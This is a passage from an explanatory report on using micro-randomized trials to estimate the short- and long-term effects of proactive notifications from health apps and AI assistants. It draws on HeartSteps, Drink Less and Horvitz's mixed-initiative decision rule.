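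Observations from the same person are related, so the analysis has to cluster standard errors by person, with an extra correction for trials of 50 people or fewer. Common statistical software can do all this. However, in the 2021 tutorial, Qian and colleagues show that multilevel models, a usual choice for repeated measurements, can give biased effect estimates if they include variables that earlier messages may have changed. A person's recent step count is one such variable, and it is also among the most useful for prediction.

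In HeartSteps the probability of sending was constant, so every weight is 1. The follow-up trial described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* personalizes the probabilities, so it needs the weights. The method is still in common use, and *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (2026), which analyzes texts to people in cardiac rehabilitation, calls it standard.

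### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many proximal outcomes are yes or no, such as whether the user did at least ten minutes of job searching. In their 2020 paper, Qian and colleagues define the effect on such an outcome as a ratio of two probabilities. If 30 percent of users search without a message and 36 percent with one, the ratio is 1.2. The formula uses its logarithm:

β(t, s) = log ( E[ Y(Āₜ₋₁, 1) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ] / E[ Y(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ] )

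The estimator uses the same weighting and centering but removes the effect of a message by division. If the true ratio is 1.2, dividing the 36 percent by 1.2 gives 30 percent, the same as without a message. The analyst looks for the ratio that makes the two groups match. As before, the working model for the outcome without a message can be wrong. In simulations with 30 people, the estimator recovered the true average almost exactly. A related estimator, which the researchers deliberately misused by assuming the same ratio at every moment, was off by about a tenth.

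Qian and colleagues preferred this ratio to the odds ratio partly because it is easier to interpret, though a model built on it can predict probabilities above 1. Readers also need the underlying percentages, since a ratio can mislead them about where messages do the most good. A message that raises the share of users who act from 5 to 10 percent doubles it, while one that raises it from 40 to 52 percent multiplies it by only 1.3. But the second message gets 12 more people in every hundred to act, compared with 5 for the first.

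### HeartSteps

The main analysis of the 42-day HeartSteps trial covers 37 people. In pilot tests, people missed about one suggestion a day because they had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket. The researchers therefore raised the probability of sending a suggestion from 0.4 to 0.6, so that people would receive three a day and see about two. The proximal outcome is the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point, whereas the 2015 paper by Klasnja and colleagues specified 60 minutes. People need time to act on a suggestion, so 5 or even 15 minutes would have been too short, but over an hour, normal variation in step counts could hide the effect of a minute's movement.

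Half of the suggestions proposed a walk of two to five minutes. The other half, called "anti-sedentary" suggestions, proposed a minute or two of movement such as stretching.

The trial measured the effect of sending a suggestion, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading one because people missed about a third of the suggestions. Analyzing only the suggestions that people saw wouldn't solve this. Researchers would have to compare those suggestions with moments when the trial sent nothing but people would have seen a suggestion, and nobody knows which moments those were.

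On average, sending a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14 percent, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The tutorial by Qian and colleagues gives the estimate on a logarithmic scale as 0.131, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.268. That interval corresponds to a range from 1 percent fewer steps to 31 percent more, so the evidence for an average effect is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.06).

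The evidence that the effect shrank over time is stronger. On the first day, a suggestion increased steps by 66 percent. The effect then fell by 0.018 a day on the logarithmic scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), and halfway through the trial it was 16 percent. One possible explanation is that people tired of the suggestions. Qian later found that early suggestions also had larger long-term effects than late ones.

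These figures assume that the effect declined in a straight line. That line reaches zero around day 29 and implies that by the last day a suggestion reduced steps by 21 percent. But a straight line may fit the final weeks badly, so this analysis alone is not enough to conclude that the suggestions became harmful. Still, the average of 14 percent is a poor description of both the first week and the last.

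### What a moderator can show

The effect also seemed to depend on location. A walking suggestion increased steps by about 53 percent when people were at home or at work, and by about 5 percent when they were elsewhere. The difference only just reached statistical significance (0.377 on the logarithmic scale, 95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.753), and the anti-sedentary suggestions showed no such pattern.

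Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that being at home or at work made the suggestions more effective, because the trial randomized suggestions but not locations. People at home or at work may have been sitting for longer, been in less of a hurry, or received their suggestions at different times of day. Qian and colleagues note that location might be a proxy for how easy a person is to interrupt.

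The HeartSteps researchers did randomize a moderator. Each evening, the software prompted people, with probability 0.5, to plan the next day's activity. Because chance determined who got the prompt, any difference in the effect of the next day's suggestions would be due to the prompt. The researchers found no clear difference (0.046, 95 percent confidence interval −0.228 to 0.320), but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful one.

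The same distinction matters for the worked example, in which a message reduces focused work by 3 minutes when sent mid-task and increases it by 1 minute when sent between tasks. This is a good reason for the assistant to stop sending messages mid-task, as long as being mid-task reliably indicates a bad moment, even if it isn't the cause. If the effects stay the same when users get fewer messages, this rule would change the average effect per available decision point from a loss of 1.4 minutes to a gain of 0.4 minutes.

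It is less clear that the assistant should hold a mid-task message until the user finishes. Perhaps people are mid-task mostly on days when they have a deadline, and a message on those days does harm whenever it arrives. Waiting would then only postpone the harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomize the timing of mid-task messages as well.

### Drink Less

Drink Less is an app for people in the United Kingdom who want to drink less alcohol. Its users keep a diary of their drinking, and the standard version reminds them at 11 a.m. every day to fill it in. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, moved the decision point to 8 p.m., when people tended to use the app most. Every evening for 30 days, the software sent each user the standard reminder with probability 0.3, one of 30 new messages with probability 0.3, or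 nothing with probability 0.4. The new messages recommended features of the app as ways to drink less. The proximal outcome was whether the user opened the app between 8 and 9 p.m.

Among the 349 users in the analysis, a notification made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app in that hour (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 4.3). The standard reminder and the new messages worked about equally well. Users opened the app on 3.6 percent of evenings without a notification and on 12 to 13 percent of evenings with one, so a hundred notifications led users to open the app on about nine more evenings.

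Over the 24 hours after each decision point, the ratio fell to 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.34). Users opened the app within a day after 28 percent of the decision points without a notification and about 35 percent of those with one. The difference of almost seven percentage points is smaller than the nine points in the first hour, which suggests that about a quarter of the extra evening visits came from people who would have opened the app later anyway. A trial that measured only the first hour would have counted all the extra visits as gains.

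The notifications did not clearly keep people using the app longer. Bell and colleagues compared the randomized messages with two other groups, one that got the usual 11 a.m. reminder and one that got no notifications. They counted someone as having stopped using the app after seven days without a visit. The median user stopped after 11 days with either kind of notification and after 7 days without any, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). The trial was too small to settle the question, since the two extra groups had 121 and 98 people and the researchers had wanted 400 in each. For the same reason, they could not tell whether the effect of notifications faded over the month.

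None of these results shows whether the notifications helped anyone drink less. The outcome is whether people opened the app, so someone who looks at the screen for five seconds and pours another glass of wine counts the same as someone who decides to stop for the night. Bell and colleagues defend this outcome because users see a summary of their drinking whenever they open the app, which gives them a chance to benefit. But they could not check whether people took that chance. Users skipped many diary entries and filled in others days later, so the researchers judged the diaries too unreliable to measure drinking. Visits were slightly longer in the group that got no notifications, with a median of 43 seconds compared with 36 for the 11 a.m. reminder.

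Researchers tested the app's effect on drinking in a separate trial. Its protocol, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the smartphone app, Drink Less*, compares people who receive an email recommending the app with people referred to a health service web page. The primary outcome is the change in weekly alcohol consumption after six months. Oldham, Beard and colleagues (2024) report the completed trial in *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*. The trial can show whether recommending the app reduces drinking, but it can't isolate the effect of an 8 p.m. notification.

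### Choosing a proximal outcome for an assistant

Companies that make AI assistants could easily repeat the Drink Less trial with their own messages, and would probably find that the messages get people to open the assistant. To learn whether the messages help people, they need to measure a different outcome. The table compares some candidates for the job-search check-in.

| Outcome | Can researchers measure it without a message? | Main weakness |
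|---|---|---|
| User replies to the message | No | Has no equivalent at silent moments |
| User opens the assistant within an hour | Yes | Counts all use as good, even when the user gains nothing |
| User spends ten minutes on the job search in the next hour | Yes | The time may come out of job searching planned for later |
| Minutes of focused work in the next half hour | Yes | Counts every useful interruption as harm |
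| User's rating of mood or stress an hour later | Yes, if the assistant asks in both cases | The question is another interruption, and a message may change who answers |
| User mutes the assistant that day | Yes | Happens rarely, and misses people who put up with bad messages |

The best outcome to measure depends on what the message is for. Ten minutes of job searching is a reasonable outcome for the check-in because it exists to help with the job search. For a message saying that the user's flight now leaves an hour earlier, the obvious outcome is whether she catches it. Most health apps have one goal, so their designers can use one proximal outcome for thousands of messages. A general-purpose assistant might write about a flight, an internet bill and a job application on the same day. Its makers will have to define outcomes for each kind of message or use general ones such as focus and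 mood, which are less sensitive to what any particular message was meant to do.

General outcomes are still useful for detecting harm. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) analyzes a trial in which notifications about physical activity increased people's steps, but notifications about mood lowered their mood scores by 0.017 on average. The drop is tiny and may not matter to anyone, but the designers wanted mood to improve, and counting how many people opened the notifications could not have revealed the drop. It was statistically significant only with two newer, more precise versions of weighted and centered least squares, not with the standard version. A trial that finds no harm to mood may therefore be too imprecise to detect it.

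Measuring an outcome automatically, as the HeartSteps wristbands did, avoids interrupting people with questions but can introduce errors. The cardiac rehabilitation researchers analyzed Apple Watch and Fitbit users separately because the two devices measure activity differently. Focused work is harder to measure than steps. An assistant that can see only the user's laptop might record an hour of reading on paper as inactivity. If this happens equally often with and without a message, it mostly adds noise. But if a message brings people back to the laptop, their focus would appear to improve even if they had been working just as hard on paper.

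The length of the measurement period can also change the conclusion. In their tutorial, Qian and colleagues point out that HeartSteps users who walked after a suggestion might have walked less that evening. A 30-minute step count would miss this. For the check-in, the company could keep the one-hour outcome, which is the most likely to detect an effect, and also record total job searching over the next 24 hours. Later check-ins would add noise to the daily total, but randomization would make them equally likely whether or not the first message was sent, unless that message had made the user less available. If the messages increased job searching in the first hour but not over the whole day, users would only be searching earlier, which would hardly justify two interruptions a day.

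## Estimating long-term effects

Even if check-ins increase job searching over a whole day, users may be no better off three months later. Their well-being at that point is the check-in trial's distal outcome, and the methods for estimating immediate effects can't link it to any particular message. In 2025 Qian proposed a way to do this and tried it on HeartSteps. The evidence on such effects comes from health apps and platforms such as Facebook and Netflix, not from AI assistants.

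### Why a short-term gain may not last

A message can improve the proximal outcome without changing the distal one. In *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions: Experimental Design Considerations*, Walton, Collins and colleagues (2020) point out that designers may pick a proximal outcome that doesn't lead to the result they care about. For example, a job-seeker whose CV puts employers off gains little from sending it to more of them. The message's effect may also be too weak to matter months later, or people may compensate by doing less at other times.

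Technology companies have a similar problem, since most of their experiments last two weeks or less but their goals are quarterly or annual. In 2026, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities met for a day to discuss it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what they agreed on. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time.

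This is less reassuring for assistants because the companies mostly compared similar measures, such as product use this week and product use later. The check-in trial requires inferring well-being from ten minutes of job searching, which is much less direct. One of the known exceptions also involves notifications. When Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first, which would have counted against the change in a two-week test, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group.

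### Changing one decision

Qian defines the distal causal excursion effect by changing a single decision and leaving all the others as the trial makes them. Take the 14:00 decision point on day 10 of the check-in trial. In one imagined version of the trial, the assistant sends the check-in to every user who is available at that point. In the other, it sends nothing to anyone. Every other decision, before and after, still depends on the usual random draw. The effect is the difference in average well-being three months after the start:

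τ(t, s) = E[ Y(Dₜ¹) − Y(Dₜ⁰) | Sₜ = s ]

Y is the distal outcome, which researchers measure once per person. Dₜ¹ is the trial's schedule of random draws, except that the user gets a message at point t if available, and Dₜ⁰ is the same schedule with no message at point t. Sₜ contains any moderators, as it does for the proximal effect.

Nobody observes either imagined version, so estimating the effect requires assumptions. Every option must have a probability above zero at each decision point when the user is available. Given the recorded history, the choice of option must also be unrelated to how the user would have fared with or without the message. A micro-randomized trial guarantees both conditions. It can't guarantee that one user's messages don't affect other users' outcomes, but this is a reasonable assumption for well-being.

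Under these assumptions, weighting can recover the effect from the trial's data:

τ(t) = E[ (p¹/p) × Y − (p⁰/p) × Y ]

Here p is the probability that the trial would do what it actually did at point t, and p¹ and p⁰ are its probabilities under Dₜ¹ and Dₜ⁰. Suppose 1,000 users reach the 14:00 point and 800 of them are available. The assistant sends the check-in to 400 and stays silent with the other 400. To estimate average well-being under Dₜ¹, the analyst counts each of the 400 recipients twice, because p is 0.5, and leaves out the 400 available users without a message. She counts the 200 unavailable users once, because the assistant would have been silent with them anyway. For Dₜ⁰, she counts the 400 available users without a message twice and the 200 unavailable users once. The unavailable users contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel out of the difference. If recipients later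 average 61 out of 100 for well-being and the available users without a message average 60, the effect is 0.8 × (61 − 60) = 0.8 points.

The full estimator also subtracts a prediction of each user's outcome to reduce noise. As in weighted and centered least squares, a wrong prediction doesn't bias the result. Qian tested the estimator on simulated trials of 30 to 500 people, using a deliberately faulty prediction model. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. Two standard methods for repeated treatments were badly biased on the same data because neither was designed to estimate this effect.

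### Counting lost availability

The proximal effect covers only moments when the user is available, and only the time until the next measurement. The distal effect covers the rest of the trial, so it also includes how a message affects the user's later availability.

Suppose a trial has two decision points and everyone is available at the first. A message at the first directly raises well-being by 2 points, and a message at the second would raise it by 3. But the first message annoys some users into muting the assistant, which cuts the share available at the second decision point from 90 to 50 percent. Since the assistant messages half of those available, the average user loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6 points of benefit. The distal effect of the first message is therefore 1.4 points instead of 2.

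If the second message were harmful, muting would protect users from it, and that benefit would count toward the first message's distal effect. Lost availability therefore changes the distal effect only through what users miss, good or bad. For the same reason, the distal effect depends on how many other messages the trial sends.

A short test can easily miss an increase in users turning off notifications, because few people change their notification settings in any given week. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports an experiment on users of an online platform in which a higher limit on notifications slightly increased the number of people who used the product each day. The share of users whom notifications could still reach drifted downward, but too few users became unreachable for the difference to be statistically significant.

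### HeartSteps in week six

Qian applied the method to the 37 people in HeartSteps. They were available at about 80 percent of the 210 decision points, and whenever they were available, they received a suggestion with probability 0.6. The distal outcome was a person's average daily step count in week 6, as a stand-in for a habit of being active. Qian estimated how the suggestions from weeks 1 to 5, which cover 175 decision points, affected that step count.

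On average, sending a suggestion instead of staying silent raised daily steps in week 6 by 69 (95 percent confidence interval −107 to 245). Qian then modeled the effect as changing linearly over time. The estimated effect was 344 steps for a suggestion at the first decision point (95 percent confidence interval −74 to 761) and changed by −3.4 steps with each later point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian concluded that early suggestions have a stronger long-term effect than later ones, and advised designers to put their most intensive support near the start.

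The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All three intervals include zero, and the conclusion depends mainly on the decline of 3.4 steps. The interval for that decline corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so a trend at least this steep, up or down, would appear in about one trial in ten even if the timing of a suggestion made no difference to week 6.

The size of the first estimate is another reason for doubt. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, the trial's original analysis, found that a suggestion at the start of the study added 167 steps in the next half hour. An extra 344 steps a day in week 6 comes to about 2,400 steps over that week, or 14 times the immediate effect, five weeks after a single notification. Chance is a more likely explanation for much of that increase than a habit started by the notification, because the estimate is based on only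 37 outcomes, one from each person.

Qian also fitted a flexible curve, which doesn't match the straight line very well. The line falls from the first day and reaches zero around the end of week 3, while the curve rises until the end of week 1 and then falls to zero around the end of week 2. The very first suggestions were therefore the most valuable according to the line, but not according to the curve. Early suggestions may still matter more, since their immediate effect was clearly larger, but this would have to be tested in a much bigger trial before designers rely on it.

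People also kept receiving random suggestions during week 6, so the estimates describe people who were still in the program and could be different for people whose suggestions had stopped.

### Which route the effect takes

HeartSteps was designed on the theory that short walks after suggestions would become a habit. In *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, Qian (2025) tested this by splitting the distal effect into an indirect and a direct effect. The indirect effect is the part that occurs through a person's steps in the half hour after the decision point. The direct effect is everything else, including walks later that day and any lasting change in how people think about exercise.

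To separate them, Qian imagines sending a suggestion but holding the next half hour's steps at what they would have been without it. If θ¹⁰ is the average outcome in that case, θ¹¹ the average with a suggestion and its usual steps, and θ⁰⁰ the average without a suggestion, then:

θ¹¹ − θ⁰⁰ = (θ¹¹ − θ¹⁰) + (θ¹⁰ − θ⁰⁰)

The first bracket is the indirect effect and the second is the direct effect. The table gives the results in daily steps in week 6, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The two effects don't add up exactly to the total because the total comes from the earlier analysis, which used somewhat different models.

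| | Average over weeks 1–5 | At the first decision point | Change with each later point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 69 (−107 to 245) | 344 (−74 to 761) | −3.4 (−7.5 to 0.7) |
| Indirect effect | 25 (−3 to 53) | 73 (26 to 120) | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.1) |
| Direct effect | 32 (−110 to 174) | 208 (−124 to 539) | −2.0 (−5.0 to 0.9) |

The indirect effect of early suggestions is the best evidence from HeartSteps that a message had any long-term effect, and that early ones had more. The intervals for this effect and for its decline both exclude zero. However, because HeartSteps randomized suggestions but not walking, the analysis relies on an untestable assumption that, among people with the same recorded history and the same random assignment, nothing else that influences the week 6 outcome also influences how much they walk in the half hour after assignment.

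This is doubtful for HeartSteps. Active people tend to walk more in any half hour and in week 6, whether or not their phones prompt them. The models adjusted for location and for steps in the previous half hour, which capture a person's general level of activity only roughly. If some of that difference remains after adjustment, the analysis will attribute steps to the early walk that the person would have taken anyway, and the indirect effect will look too large.

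Splitting an assistant's effect would be most useful when a message helps in one way and harms in another. Suppose each check-in raises a user's well-being by 0.3 points because she spends more time looking for work, but lowers it by 0.5 points because she spends less time with friends in the evening. The total effect is −0.2 points, but a company that measured only job searching would conclude that the check-in was a success. If the company knew both effects, it could keep the morning check-ins and try dropping the ones at 19:00.

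Researchers can run both analyses with MRTAnalysis, a package for the statistics program R. *Exploratory Analysis for Micro-Randomized Trial (MRT)* (Qian, 2026) explains how to use it to estimate distal effects on continuous outcomes, such as a well-being score. According to d3c's *About this code*, the journal *Biometrics* has accepted the paper on distal effects, and the paper on mediation is under review.

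### One message and a whole policy

A company deciding whether to let its assistant message users first needs to know how having such an assistant affects people. The distal causal excursion effect measures something narrower, the effect of one message on someone who gets all the others. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* likewise notes that excursion effects on proximal outcomes don't compare always sending with never sending, but that their sign shows whether sending more often in a given situation would improve on the trial's own policy.

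Adding up the effects of single messages gives the effect of the whole policy only if each message has the same effect no matter how many others the person received. In HeartSteps, 69 extra steps at each of 175 decision points would come to about 12,000 extra steps a day, which is not believable for a group of sedentary adults. Part of the problem is that the 69-step estimate is so uncertain, but if the effect of a message depends on how many others were sent, the sum would be wrong even with perfect estimates.

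Suppose that one check-in a day is enough to keep a user on track, that this is worth 1 point of well-being, and that further check-ins that day add nothing. If a trial has five decision points a day and sends a check-in at each with probability 0.5, a check-in makes a difference only when none is sent at the other four, which happens one time in sixteen. Each check-in therefore has an average effect of 0.06 points, and the five effects add up to 0.31. Yet the trial's schedule is worth 0.97 points a day compared with no check-ins, because the user nearly always gets at least one. Adding up the individual effects would miss two thirds of the benefit.

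The sum can also have the wrong sign, as it would for the hypothetical thesis student, who wrote less overall because she started waiting for prompts. A micro-randomized trial can't reveal this kind of harm, however long it runs, if every participant has the assistant. In the check-in trial, almost everyone who completes all the draws receives some messages, so any claim about how participants would do without check-ins is an extrapolation.

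Even if the effects did add up, a micro-randomized trial would be an inefficient way to measure their total. Suppose the 56 check-ins together changed well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, with each contributing equally. By the formula used earlier for a constant effect, the trial would need about 22,000 users to detect the effect of one check-in. A trial that gave check-ins to half its users and none to the other half would need about 785 to detect the total, because it compares users who got 56 check-ins with users who got none. The micro-randomized trial compares users who happened to get 50 with users who happened to get 62.

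### Randomizing people as well as moments

A hybrid design combines the two kinds of trial by randomizing people to different programs, once or every few weeks, and randomizing messages from moment to moment within a program. *Design of Experiments with Sequential Randomizations on Multiple Timescales* (2023) describes the general approach.

Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey (2026), in *Evaluating time-varying treatment effects in hybrid SMART-MRT designs*, analyze the example of M-Bridge, a study that aimed to reduce heavy drinking among first-year college students. The researchers randomly assigned 591 students to start a web-based program either before the fall semester or during its first month. They randomly assigned the 158 students who later reported heavy drinking to receive either an email about sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online health coach. Every two weeks, students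 who were still tracking their drinking received a reminder to do so, which was randomly chosen to stress the benefits either to themselves or to other people.

With this design, Li and colleagues can test whether one reminder works better than the other on average and whether it works better for students on a particular program. They do this for proximal outcomes and leave distal ones to future work. M-Bridge can't show whether reminders help at all, because it only compared one reminder with another. To test that, a trial of an assistant would need a group that gets no proactive contact. Drink Less had such a group, but it included only 98 people.

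For the job-search assistant, a hybrid trial could look like this:

| Group | Users | What the assistant does for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| No proactive contact | 400 | Answers when the user writes, and never writes first |
| Random check-ins | 400 | Sends a check-in with probability 0.5 at each available decision point, about 56 per user |
| Usual product | 400 | Decides for itself when to write, as it does for paying customers |

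All 1,200 users answer the same well-being questionnaire at the start and after three months, and the software records their job searching at the same five times each day. With 400 users per group, the trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in well-being between two groups.

The random check-ins still provide the effect of a single message at each time of day. Comparing the usual product with no contact gives the effect the company needs to know, because customers won't have an assistant that decides at random whether to message them. The no-contact group also shows how people behave when they have no message to wait for. If users in the random group search less during their silent hours than the no-contact group does at the same times, the check-ins may be replacing effort that users would have made unprompted, as happened with the thesis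 student.

The company also has to decide what happens between day 28 and the questionnaire. If everyone gets the usual product from day 29, the trial measures how much of the effect of a four-week difference lasts, which may be little. If the groups stay as they are for three months, it measures the effect of three months of contact. Either choice is sensible, but the company should make it before the trial begins. A general-purpose assistant might also have to keep sending urgent warnings to the no-contact group, such as notice of a changed flight. The comparison would then be with an assistant that sends only urgent warnings.

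### What to measure after three months

Companies already know how to measure one long-term outcome, which is whether people keep using the product. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results. But continued use is weak evidence that users are better off. In an experiment that LSE Business Review (2020) describes, researchers randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for a time. Their well-being improved slightly, and several weeks after the experiment they were using the Facebook app 22 percent less than the control group. An analyst who looked only at use would have recorded this as a loss. However, the experiment removed a whole social network, so it does not show what fewer messages from an AI assistant would do.

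Progress on the user's own goals is probably the best distal outcome for a general-purpose assistant, because it applies to anything from a thesis to a job search. Researchers could ask people at the start what they want to achieve and how they would recognize progress, then ask them to judge their progress three months later. But goals change. Someone who gives up her job search to go back to college may count as a failure on her original goal yet be delighted with the result, so researchers need to ask about satisfaction as well.

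An evening message could increase loneliness by taking the place of a call to a friend, or reduce it by reminding the user to make one. Researchers can measure loneliness with a standard questionnaire, as in a four-week trial of chatbot conversations.

Dependence is harder to measure because heavy use of a helpful tool is not a problem in itself. To test for it, researchers could switch off proactive contact in all of the trial's groups for the week before the final questionnaire and record how much job searching people still do. If the users who had received check-ins now do less than those who never had any, the check-ins have left them worse at managing alone.

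Studies should also test users' skills without the assistant's help. A user who has written twenty applications with an assistant may have become better at writing them, or may only have learned to send what the assistant wrote. Asking her to write one alone would show which. Louie and colleagues came close to this in their trial of simulated therapy patients by measuring how well students did in their next practice session, but they analyzed only such immediate effects, so nobody knows whether any improvement would have lasted.

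Three months may not be long enough to measure any of these outcomes. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted estimated that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. In an advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

A company that can't wait for long-term results could look for a surrogate, an early measure that predicts them. It might find that users who rate their week highly in week 2 have higher well-being in the spring. But people with easier lives probably score well at both times, so the early rating may predict well-being without showing how changing the assistant would affect it. In the Pandora experiment, predictions from ordinary user records sometimes even had the wrong sign. For this reason, the workshop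 participants preferred surrogates based on past long-term experiments. Few platforms have enough of these experiments, and the companies that make proactive assistants have not yet published one that measured well-being.

### When harmed users leave

Long-term trials lose participants, and those who leave often differ from those who stay. Bell and colleagues found that 68 percent of people using the Drink Less app had stopped by day 23. If researchers had relied on the app to ask about drinking after three months, they would have heard mostly from people who liked it.

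When harmed users drop out of a study, a harmful feature can appear beneficial. Suppose users average 60 out of 100 for well-being without proactive check-ins. Check-ins raise the average to 62 for 80 percent of users and lower it to 45 for the other 20 percent, whom the messages make anxious. The true average with check-ins is therefore 58.6, a drop of 1.4 points. But if three quarters of the anxious users delete the assistant and ignore the questionnaire, the average among those who answer is 61.0, and check-ins appear to raise well-being by 1 point.

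Statistical corrections only partly solve the problem of missing outcomes. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) develops a correction for proximal outcomes that uses one model to predict which outcomes will be missing and another to predict the outcomes themselves. It gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, but it also assumes that the recorded data explain who goes missing. That could be true if anxious users give lower and lower mood ratings for a week before they leave, but not if they leave suddenly for reasons the software never recorded.

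It's better to avoid losing people in the first place. The researchers can email the final questionnaire instead of sending it through the assistant, pay people to complete it, and keep everyone in their original group even if they deleted the assistant on the second day. They should also report how many people in each group answered. Leaving is also worth counting as an outcome, but it's ambiguous for a job-search assistant because some users will leave because they found a job.

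If some answers are still missing, the researchers can work out how low the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, 15 percent of the users with check-ins did not answer. If those users average less than about 54 points, the check-ins lowered well-being, despite the better scores of everyone who replied. The researchers could then try to reach a random sample of them by phone to estimate whether their average is below 54.

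## Receptivity: when people can and will respond

A trial can show whether an assistant's messages helped, but only after people have received them. The assistant has to decide beforehand when to send each one. Most research on this decision tries to predict when a person will respond, because a response is easy to record and usually comes within minutes. Much of this field research comes from health apps, and some from ordinary phone notifications. Smaller studies, most from 2026, have tested AI assistants that offer help without being asked.

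### Four questions about one moment

Availability means that acting is safe and feasible. *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (Künzler, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) defines interruptibility as a person's ability to stop and open a notification when it arrives. Receptivity is how able and willing a person is to receive, process and use a message at a given moment, so it also covers what happens after they open the notification. Need for help is separate from these. Health researchers call it vulnerability, meaning a period when a bad outcome is more likely than usual.

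The four can come apart in almost any combination:

| Situation | Available | Interruptible | Receptive | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the airport when the flight now leaves earlier | no | no | no | yes |
| Giving a presentation with an anxiety disorder | yes | no | no | yes |
| Standing in a shop queue when the assistant suggests rewriting a CV | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relaxing on the sofa with the day's application already sent | yes | yes | yes | no |
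| Lonely and awake at 2 a.m. | yes | yes | yes | yes, but perhaps not a long chat now |

Künzler and colleagues use the example of a presentation. An app should offer calming advice before the talk and perhaps afterward, but should not show it on the screen during the talk.

The person awake at 2 a.m. is a harder case. She might have been better off asleep, even if she answers within seconds, writes for an hour and rates the conversation highly. Those measures would make it look like an excellent moment for a message, and only an outcome such as her sleep or her mood the next day could show otherwise. A useful message can also look like a failure. Someone in a meeting may read on her lock screen that her flight has moved, leave early and catch it, yet the notification would be logged as ignored because she never tapped it.

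People in need may also be the least willing to hear from an app. *Theoretically-Based Emotion Regulation Strategies Using a Mobile App and Wearable Sensor*, a study of homeless adolescent mothers, used a sensor to send alerts at stressful moments. Some mothers found the alerts well timed, while others found them irritating. The researchers suggested that alerts might be better for some people if sent when stress is just beginning to rise.

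A system can ask about need and receptivity separately. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a two-week pilot in which a chatbot asked older adults each afternoon whether they had already done a suggested healthy activity. On an average day, 81 percent answered, but only 27 percent reported that they still needed the prompt. Of those, an average of 83 percent were willing to do the activity, and 69 percent later said they had done it. A designer who looked only at the response rate would have greatly overestimated how often the prompt was useful.

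### Horvitz's rule for when to act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for software that shares the initiative with its user. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar without asking and filled in the details.

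The rule compares expected utilities, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Let q be the probability that the user wants the help now. The benefit B is how much better off she is with the help than without it if she wants it, and the cost C is how much worse off she is if she doesn't. The software should act when

q × B > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently when q > C / (B + C).

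Suppose the job-search assistant could open a draft of the next application on the user's screen. The values below are invented and run from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help now | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the draft | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 0.9 |

B is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and C is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. If the assistant estimates q at 0.45, opening the draft has an expected value of 0.78, compared with 0.675 for silence, so it should open the draft if those are its only options. Asking first is better still, because it is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. With these values the assistant should stay silent when q is below 0.2, ask when q is between 0.2 and 0.5, and open the draft when q is above 0.5.

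The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted draft might be worth only 0.1. That raises C to 0.8 and the threshold for opening the draft rather than staying silent to 0.57, so an assistant with q at 0.45 should no longer open it unasked. It can still ask first, unless the question would disturb her too. If an unwanted question is worth only 0.4, asking has an expected value of 0.58 and silence 0.675, so the assistant should stay silent. If she is in a hurry and would suffer more without help, B rises and the threshold falls.

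Horvitz also studied how long an assistant should wait before offering help. People spent more time on long emails before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut waited longer after they opened one. It could learn each user's habits by recording how long they took to open the calendar on their own.

The rule is sound, but it depends on values that designers usually have to guess, and a good estimate of what people want can't correct a bad guess about how a message affects them. For the person awake at 2 a.m., if q is 0.95 and the values in the table also apply to starting a conversation, writing to her is worth 0.98 and silence 0.43, so the assistant writes. But if counting the lost sleep lowers the value of a wanted conversation from 1.0 to 0.3, silence is better however certain the assistant is that she wants to talk.

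The missing quantity, q × B − (1 − q) × C, is the average effect of acting in a given context. Researchers can estimate it with a micro-randomized trial, as long as they measure an outcome that reflects what matters to the user.

### Measuring and predicting responses

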